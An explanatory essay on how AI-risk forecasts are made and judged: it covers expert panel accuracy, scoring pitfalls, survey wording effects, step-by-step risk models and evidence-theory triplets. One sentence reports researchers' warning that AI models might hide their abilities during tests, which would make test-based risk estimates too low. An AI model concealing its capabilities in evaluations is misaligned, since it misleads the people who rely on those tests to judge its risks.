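The organisers had hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust. They found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. Neither those who are more worried about the risks nor those who are less worried can therefore claim that the better forecasters agree with them. These results don't rule out a link, because the groups' scores were so close together that luck may explain much of the variation, which would hide a real connection.

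On the four AI outcomes alone, the experts did better than the superforecasters, and AI experts were also more worried about AI. But all four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in AI models, so they are closer to one test than to four. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

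### Two Millennium problems in three months

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September 2025 LEAP's organisers asked experts when AI would solve another or substantially help to solve one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance of this happening by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance of about 30% or less and a quarter gave 81% or more.

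Forecasters with low estimates argued that olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques, whereas the Millennium problems need new concepts and perhaps a new kind of AI. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Those with high estimates pointed out that mathematical proofs can be checked, which helps developers train AI. They also cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems.

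On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that an internal AI system produced the proof, and the company also released a version that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but controversial. Much of the controversy was over credit, because two rival researchers had been working on closely related equations. The dispute hardly matters for LEAP's question, since the rivals were also using AI.

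On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in the proof-checking language Lean. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

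### What an early event shows about calibration

Strictly speaking, LEAP's question is still open. Under the rules in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, it resolves as "yes" only after the Clay institute credibly reports that someone has found a solution. If people and AI worked together, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important, and unlikely to have been produced without AI.

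The Clay institute's president called the Riemann proof "an announcement of historic significance", but the institute has not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* explains that the prize rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and then two years of acceptance by mathematicians before a committee meets. LEAP's rules don't require a prize, so an earlier statement from the institute could be enough for the 2027 question to resolve as "yes". If the organisers wait for the whole prize process, the question will resolve as "no" even though AI had helped to solve two of the problems by November 2026.

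Some panel members gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because they had noticed the waiting period, so the median of 10% partly reflects how they expected committees to act.

If the organisers do count the proofs, the 60% forecast for 2040 looks fairly good, because the experts thought "yes" was more likely than "no". The 10% forecast for 2027 looks poor, with a Brier score of 0.81. But calibration can't be judged from one forecast, since one in ten of a well-calibrated person's 10% forecasts should come true. Telling an unlucky miss from a habit requires checking how many of a large set of 10% forecasts came true.

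A single event can provide more evidence about which experts to believe. The most optimistic tenth of the panel had given it at least a 44.5% chance of happening by 2027, and the most sceptical quarter had given it 3% or less. The event was about 15 times as likely on the first view as on the second, so someone who had thought the two groups equally credible on AI and mathematics should now favour the optimists by about 15 to 1. This evidence only concerns mathematics, however, and someone could be right about Navier–Stokes but wrong about how governments would respond to a dangerous AI system.

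Scoring forecasts before their questions' deadlines can also be misleading. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 events a 60% chance of happening by 2040, and five happen in the first year. Those five questions resolve as "yes", but none can resolve as "no" until 2040. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions will find that every event given a 60% chance happened, and will wrongly conclude that the forecasters were too cautious.

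Forecasts for FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, show the same problem. LEAP's median expert expected the best AI score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The United Nations panel has already reported a top score of 88%. If that score is on the same set of problems, both forecasts were too low, because the best score can't go down. But a forecast that was too high can't be proved wrong until 2030, so early results make forecasters seem more prone to underestimating progress than they are.

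Even public results may be hard to agree on. LEAP's fifth wave included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that the published summary left out much of the superforecasters' answer. The Forecasting Research Institute later announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI models keep improving. Good Judgment works with superforecasters and has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair, because matching a two-year-old result doesn't show that the models match superforecasters working today.

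### Who was too slow, and who was too fast

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, but found that even the forecasts in that article underestimated the pace of progress.

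Some leaders' predictions were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, which did not happen.

The best-documented case of experts forecasting faster progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. They were grading a scenario they had both worked on, but they had little to gain from reporting that it had been too fast. Readers therefore can't correct for past errors by moving every forecast date earlier, because the right correction depends on who made the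 forecast.

Being wrong about speed should affect estimates of catastrophe, but perhaps by less than it seems. A forecaster who accepts LEAP's medians for a catastrophe by 2100, and sees a 30% chance of rapid progress and a 70% chance of slow progress, has an overall estimate of 4.4%. If the events of 2026 raise the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the estimate becomes:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

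The forecaster has greatly revised a view about technology but raised their estimate of the risk by less than two percentage points. Most of the disagreement about catastrophe is over what would happen once very capable systems exist, and mathematical proofs are little help with that.

### Telling 1% from 3%

Suppose two forecasters judge a long series of unrelated possible disasters. One gives each a 1% chance and the other gives each 3%. If a disaster doesn't happen, the 1% forecaster has a Brier score of 0.0001 and the 3% forecaster has 0.0009. If it does happen, they score 0.9801 and 0.9409. The 3% forecaster's score is worse by 0.0008 for each disaster that doesn't happen and better by 0.0392 for each one that does, so their average scores are equal if one in 50 happens.

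A worse forecaster can easily win by luck. If all 38 of the tournament's resolved questions had been about disasters of this kind, each with a 3% probability, there would have been a 31% chance (0.97³⁸) that none happened. A forecaster who said 1% would then have beaten one who said 3%.

A sensible way to choose between two forecasters is to count the disasters and pick the forecaster whose predictions make that count more probable. The next table shows how often this method would pick the wrong forecaster for different numbers of forecasts.

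| Unrelated forecasts | Disasters expected at 1% | Disasters expected at 3% | Judge picks 3% if there are at least | Error if 1% is right | Error if 3% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1 | 32% | 31% |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 530 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 10 | 4% | 4% |

Bringing both errors below 5% takes about 530 forecasts. If organisers could find 20 suitable questions a year, they would need more than 26 years. The questions would also have to be unrelated, and questions about AI are not. A single breakthrough or law could change the outcome of dozens of them at once, so 530 might provide no more information than a few dozen unrelated ones.

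The calculation is also generous in assuming that someone who is good at judging one kind of disaster is good at judging the rest. Nardo (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, was mostly right about technology, including the shift from chatbots to agents, but its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. Nardo argues that forecasters earned their reputations by extending trends in computing power and test scores, and that these methods don't work for politics.

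An AI catastrophe would require someone to build a dangerous system, and companies and governments to fail to stop it. AI specialists have a track record mainly in forecasting technical developments, and superforecasters earned theirs on political questions that resolved within months. Hardly anyone has a long record of forecasting both together.

### Small changes in wording

Even specialists can give very different answers to similar questions. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, respondents gave a higher median probability to AI causing extinction or disempowerment in one specific way than to AI causing it in any way at all.

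Their answers about timing were even harder to reconcile. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every occupation the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do all tasks should be able to do all occupations. Perhaps "every task" made respondents think of a powerful computer, while "every occupation" made them think of nurses, judges and plumbers. The change in wording moved the date by almost 70 years, a much larger gap than in most of the expert disagreements that reach the news.

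The format of the answer can matter even more when the event is very unlikely. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction. The median was a few per cent among people who answered in percentages, and below one in a million among those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000". A difference that large can't come from different beliefs about the world.

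One likely cause is that people tend to give percentages as whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1. Someone who thinks extinction is "extremely unlikely" writes 1% or 2%. When asked for odds, the same person has to think of a large number, and a million is a familiar one. The odds are not necessarily more accurate, because "one in a million" is also a figure of speech. Most people probably have no settled probability in mind, so their answer depends on the format.

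Superforecasters are more used to decimals and do give estimates below 1%, such as their median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. Specialists favour round numbers, so the medians in their surveys can jump from 5% to 10%.

### How a share of votes became a probability

The clearest reporting error in this field concerned LEAP's 23% figure for rapid AI progress. The organisers had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for what had happened. But the first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (November 2025) presented the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability that the scenario would occur.

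A predicted share of votes is not a probability, and it isn't possible to work out one from the other. Consider two experts with very different views:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 25% | 5% |
| Votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | 80% | 80% |
| Votes for "rapid" if it isn't | 4% | 20% |
| Average share of votes expected | 23% | 23% |

Expert A thinks rapid progress is five times as likely as expert B does, but they give the same answer because expert B trusts the panel's judgement less.

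The essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) raised this problem, among others, and the institute changed its report and announcement to state that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. An earlier correction had dealt with a smaller fault. The question asked which scenario would match best, so nobody had forecast that every detail of the rapid scenario would come true.

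The institute corrected the description, but this did not change the answers it had already collected. At least one superforecaster had misread the question as asking for a probability, and others may have done the same, in which case the 23% is an average of answers to two different questions. An automatic summary beneath the institute's own announcement still states that experts see a 23% chance of very rapid progress.

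The odd question had a good reason behind it, because nobody can check objectively whether progress was "rapid", but the organisers can count votes in December 2030 and score the forecasts. They could also have asked for each expert's own probability, which was the number readers wanted. The mistake affected one of 18 questions, but that question came closest to asking how soon AI might transform the world.

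The essay mainly criticised the scenarios. Even the slow one includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, so panel members who expected less had no lower option, which could have pushed their answers upward. AI has since gone beyond the slow scenario in at least one respect, because that scenario has AI rarely finding new solutions to difficult problems. The objection about the robots is still fair. A panel may also have to choose among three scenarios that each combine several predictions. Its choice will be hard to forecast if some of those predictions come true and others don't.

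### Who replies

Even a well-worded survey records only the views of the people who answer it. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. Of the participants asked the general question about extinction or disempowerment, 47% gave that outcome at least a 10% chance. The share among all the researchers contacted could be anywhere from 7%, if none of those who didn't take part would have said 10% or more, to 92%, if all of them would have.

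A moderate bias would matter less. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as others, the true share would be about 31%, which is well below the 47% among respondents but still nearly a third of the field.

Grace and colleagues found little sign of such a bias when they looked at respondents who had thought little about the subject, and reweighting LEAP's panel also showed little sign of it.

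LEAP's organisers also compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Recruiting more economists and fewer computer scientists would therefore hardly have changed the forecasts. The organisers then checked whether careless answers might explain why the public expected less progress than experts did. They compared members of the public who had good forecasting records in other studies with those who had poor ones, and neither group consistently expected more progress.

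None of these checks covers how worried people were about AI before they were invited. Organisers could test whether this affects who replies by offering a much larger fee to a random subset of invitees. If the extra experts who replied for the money were less worried about AI, the usual risk estimates would be too high, and the size of the gap would suggest by how much.

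## What can be used instead of a single probability?

An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% may have a detailed chain of events in mind or only a general unease, and readers can't tell which from the number. Analysts can show more of the reasoning by splitting the catastrophe into steps and estimating the probability of each. They can also report how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, and how much is unknown, without combining these into one probability. Both approaches still depend on expert judgement, and nobody can yet check whether either is more accurate than asking for a single number.

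### Modelling a risk step by step

Engineers assess nuclear power stations by working out which failures would have to happen, and in what order, to cause an accident. Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI adapted this approach to AI in a method with six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The researchers' categories for cybercrime allow 560 combinations, so they keep only a few that are realistic and representative.
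2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is itself the product of several smaller steps.
3. **Estimate each factor without AI**, mostly from past incidents.
4. **Choose a measure of what AI can do**, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
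5. **Ask experts how AI would change each factor** at different levels of ability.
6. **Combine the answers by simulation.**

The factors multiply to give the harm expected in a year:

Expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In the fifth step, experts imagine an AI system that nearly always solves a particular benchmark task and anything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They use the IDEA protocol to give a best guess and a range for each factor, and repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a developer releases a new model, analysts can then use its test score to estimate the risk without assembling the experts again. The method's weak point is that there are hardly any data linking test scores to real harm.

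For the simulation, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible values, so an analyst can say, for example, that there is a 90% chance the expected yearly damage is above a billion dollars.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with 2025 AI than without AI. It was higher still with a future AI that could do every task in the chosen benchmarks, but those estimates were more uncertain because the experts were judging systems nobody had seen. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios.

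The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, because a single scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work. AI models playing the part of experts made the estimates for the other eight. Where both made estimates, the AI models gave a lower total risk and were less uncertain, especially about very capable systems. The researchers also left out most of what defenders might do in response, which probably makes the estimates too high. But their method may miss rare but enormous losses, which would make the estimates too low.

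### How the uncertainty multiplies

In a hypothetical example, a country is considering letting AI agents run its electricity grid. An analyst wants to know the chance that, within ten years, this leads to a nationwide blackout lasting several weeks. Each probability in the table is the chance of a step, given that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
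| The country hands its grid to AI agents | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| The agents cause a nationwide blackout | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Engineers can't restore power for weeks | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| All three | 0.002% | 0.15% | 4.8% |

None of the three ranges looks unreasonable, but the highest product is 2,400 times the lowest.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) explains that multiplying the extremes like this exaggerates the uncertainty, because several extreme values are unlikely to occur together. Suppose that, for each step, the low value has a one-in-four chance of being right, the middle value a one-in-two chance and the high value a one-in-four chance. If the steps are independent, all three values are low in only one case in 64. In about nine cases out of ten, the overall chance of the long blackout is between 0.01% and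 1.2%, a narrower range, though its top is still 120 times its bottom.

The median of all the cases is 0.15%, but the mean is 0.39%. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that means are misleading when each step could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and Bates thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That may fairly describe the world we probably live in, but someone working out the expected harm should still use the mean.

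### Shared causes and missing routes

The calculation assumed that errors about the three steps are independent. But if the country's regulators turn out to be careless, all three values could be high, because the government might hand over the grid sooner, test the agents less and keep fewer engineers on call. If the three values always rose and fell together, the median would stay at 0.15% but the mean would more than triple, to 1.3%.

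Murray and colleagues account for some of the links between factors by drawing the estimates for all the factors from one expert at a time, so that a pessimist's high estimates stay together. They don't model every link. For example, more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed, but the simulation treats the number of attackers and the chance of success separately. They also warn that if AI models hide their abilities during tests, all the estimates based on test scores will be too low, which would affect every scenario at once.

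A model also covers only the routes to disaster that someone thought to include. The imaginary country could lose power for weeks because criminals used AI to attack a grid that people still ran. Analysts can allow for this with a "leak", a catch-all probability for everything they left out. With a leak of 0.2% and the middle estimates, the total is:

1 − (1 − 0.0015) × (1 − 0.002) = 0.35%

More than half of this now comes from the leak, which is the kind of overall guess the analyst built the model to avoid. Murray and colleagues set their leak to zero for simplicity, but acknowledged that they had not found every route.

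Splitting a question into more detailed parts can make an estimate leave out more. An expert estimating whether engineers will restore power in time can draw on everything they know about blackouts, including things that are hard to list. If the analyst splits the question into five named obstacles, the expert has to ignore any others.

Engineers usually begin a risk assessment with parts whose failure rates they know, such as pumps and circuit breakers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that modern AI systems can't easily be divided into such parts and may fail in ways their designers never considered. They therefore ask assessors to choose a broad band for each risk, such as an order of magnitude, instead of a precise probability. For the grid, "between 0.01% and 1%" would be a better summary of the simulation than "0.39%",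 which is more precise than the analyst's knowledge justifies.

### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the problem is often with probability itself. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) distinguishes between randomness and ignorance. If someone rolls a six-sided die after seeing only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, the chance of a star is uncertain for both reasons. The roll is random, and not knowing what is on the hidden sides is ignorance. Lohn argues that ignorance is the larger problem with AI.

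Lohn borrows two measures from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory:

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for something. One side in six definitely has a star, so the Belief in a star is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Two sides are definitely blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.

A person who had to give a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance. If there were no ignorance, Belief, Plausibility and the probability would all be equal.

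For an AI catastrophe, Lohn proposes a "confidence triplet" with three parts that add up to one. C is certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is certainty that there won't, and I is ignorance. Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

Very different triplets can give the same probability. Someone with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] has plenty of evidence, most of it reassuring. Someone with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing either way. Both would say 25%, but the Plausibility is 25% for the first person and 99.7% for the second. If C rose by 0.003, the second person's probability would jump from 25% to 57%, while the first person's would hardly move.

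Triplets might also help to explain disagreements. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the sceptics' median began at 0.1% and the concerned group's at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics had far more confidence in the evidence against one. The groups would then have disagreed only about that evidence. Lohn doubts that this was the case, because the concerned participants also gave positive reasons to expect a catastrophe, but nobody asked the participants for the extra number needed to settle the question.

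### Combining two triplets

Suppose two analysts assess whether a new AI system will cause a serious accident in its first year. Analyst A's triplet is [0.1, 0.6, 0.3] and analyst B's is [0.4, 0.2, 0.4]. To combine them, multiply each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

| | B: accident (0.4) | B: no accident (0.2) | B: don't know (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: accident (0.1)** | 0.04, accident | 0.02, conflict | 0.04, accident |
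| **A: no accident (0.6)** | 0.24, conflict | 0.12, no accident | 0.24, no accident |
| **A: don't know (0.3)** | 0.12, accident | 0.06, no accident | 0.12, don't know |

When one analyst doesn't know, the other's view counts. The totals are 0.20 for an accident, 0.42 against, 0.12 for ignorance and 0.26 for conflict. Lohn describes two ways to deal with the conflict. Yager's rule adds it to the ignorance. Dempster's rule leaves it out and divides the other totals by 0.74 so that they sum to 1.

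Both rules assume that the analysts have independent evidence. If the analysts have read the same papers and drawn different conclusions, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the matching parts of the two triplets, takes the square root of each product and scales the results so that they add up to one.

| Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Yager's rule | 20% | 58% |
| Dempster's rule | 27% | 43% |
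| Logarithmic pooling | 22% | 61% |

AI experts share much of their evidence, so logarithmic pooling is probably the best of the three for them. Dempster's rule can also give absurd answers when people disagree strongly. Suppose one analyst gives a 99% probability that the next global catastrophe will be a nuclear war and 1% that it will be a pandemic, while another gives 99% to an asteroid impact and 1% to a pandemic. The pandemic is the only outcome both consider possible, so the rule gives it a probability of 100%.

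Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results, and that experts have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability. A triplet is also harder to score than an ordinary forecast, and Plausibility is close to 100% for anything that nobody has studied. Lohn suggests that high figures for AI might lead governments to act more forcefully, but if they relied on Plausibility alone, they would have to worry just as much about any disaster that no one had ruled out.

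Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The UN's climate panel already does something similar in words, using terms such as "likely" for probability and a separate scale for its confidence in each finding. Beard and colleagues recommend the panel's approach as a model for research on existential risk.

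### Should experts give a number at all?

"Unlikely" might mean 1% to one reader and 20% to another, so two officials can agree on a sentence while disagreeing about the risk. Vague predictions are also hard to prove wrong. Almost any outcome would fit a prediction that AI will make cybercrime "significantly" worse, but if analysts predict ten times the damage and nothing changes, they know they need to revise their model. Beard and colleagues found that few people who gave personal estimates of catastrophic risks stated how uncertain they were. Most gave a precise figure and hedged it with vague language.

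A decision also implies a judgement about probability, even if nobody states one. Suppose a long blackout would cost the imaginary country 500 billion dollars, and a backup control system costing 1 billion would prevent it. A government that cares only about expected cost should buy the backup if the chance of the blackout is above 0.2%. If it refuses, it is acting as though the chance is lower.

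In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object that a number can make speculation look like measurement, which they call "pseudo-quantification". They don't think the available probabilities are good enough to help governments set priorities, though they accept that governments have to set them and that waiting for firm evidence of an existential risk may mean waiting too long. Willis and colleagues had similar doubts when they chose storylines over probabilities for RAND.

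A single probability can hide how much it depends on its authors' assumptions, even when it comes from a formal model. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on modified flu viruses would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, yet the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

This is a good argument against publishing a bare figure but a weaker one for ignoring the risk, because someone who thinks the probability is unknown can't also be confident that it is small. The government deciding about the backup only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 0.2%, and a range may be enough to answer that.

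### Better methods cost more

Beard and colleagues' 2020 review collected 67 numerical claims about the likelihood of existential hazards and compared ten methods that researchers had used or could use. The ratings in the table are the reviewers' informal judgements. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on personal opinion, including every source on AI. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a disaster back to the failures that could combine to cause it. A Bayesian network, which Murray and colleagues use, can also show how one failure makes others more likely.

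| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaging a survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Delphi and similar methods | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
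| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

Beard and colleagues concluded that no method is best for every purpose. They wanted more structured elicitation, especially for AI, where most estimates came from simple surveys. Researchers have since run the 2022 forecasting tournament and the Delphi study of 24 AI risks. The highest-rated method in the table, adapting a large scientific model, works for climate change and asteroids because scientists had already built the models, but nobody has one for an AI catastrophe.

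Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied the same year. In a summary, GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum points to a pattern in the ratings: the methods that give better results are harder to use. Baum also argues that a probability of existential catastrophe has to include a judgement about severity:

Chance of existential catastrophe = chance of the event × chance that it is severe enough

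For nuclear war, the first part depends on politics and weapons, and the second on how well the survivors cope. An expert on one may know little about the other.

Baum argues that analysts don't always need a probability. An action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whether the risk is large or small. Officials often decide without looking at probabilities, and they may learn more from the analysis behind a probability than from the number itself.

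Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but thought researchers could easily improve on both. According to their review, a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, and publishing the reasoning behind an estimate takes little extra work. They said experts fail to do this because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make them less credible.

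### Which decisions need which numbers

Beard and colleagues are right that governments need some numbers to set priorities, or to judge a policy that reduces one risk and increases another. The precision required depends on the decision. The table shows three possible prices for the backup system that would prevent the 500-billion-dollar blackout, and compares them with the range from 0.01% to 1.2% and the mean of 0.39%.

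| Price of the backup | Worth buying if the chance is above | Does the range settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.004% | Yes, buy it |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | No, but the mean favours buying it |
| $10 billion | 2% | Yes, don't buy it |

Only the middle price requires a best estimate. At that price, using the mean instead of the median of 0.15% would reverse the decision.

Choosing a safeguard may not require an overall probability. In a chain of steps, halving the chance of any one step halves the chance of the disaster, so the government should start with whichever step is cheapest to halve. The model also shows where research would reduce uncertainty most. The estimates for the second and third steps each vary by a factor of 20, compared with 6 for the first, so testing the agents or rehearsing a recovery would help more than predicting when the government will hand over the grid.

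Belief and Plausibility are more useful for deciding whether to act now or learn more first. If both numbers are low, there is good evidence against the danger. If Belief is low but Plausibility is high, hardly anyone has found evidence either way, which is a reason to fund research and prefer measures that are easy to reverse. The triplets can't show how much to spend because they contain no estimate of the damage.

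Probabilities need to be most accurate when they are used for safety limits. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly set limits on a model's abilities instead, and add safeguards when a test shows that the model has passed one. Murray and colleagues object that this doesn't measure the risk itself, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards are sufficient. They hope regulators will eventually set limits on expected harm. A regulator who set the limit for a long blackout at 0.1% could not yet tell whether the imaginary grid met it, because the estimates range from a tenth of the limit to 12 times the limit.
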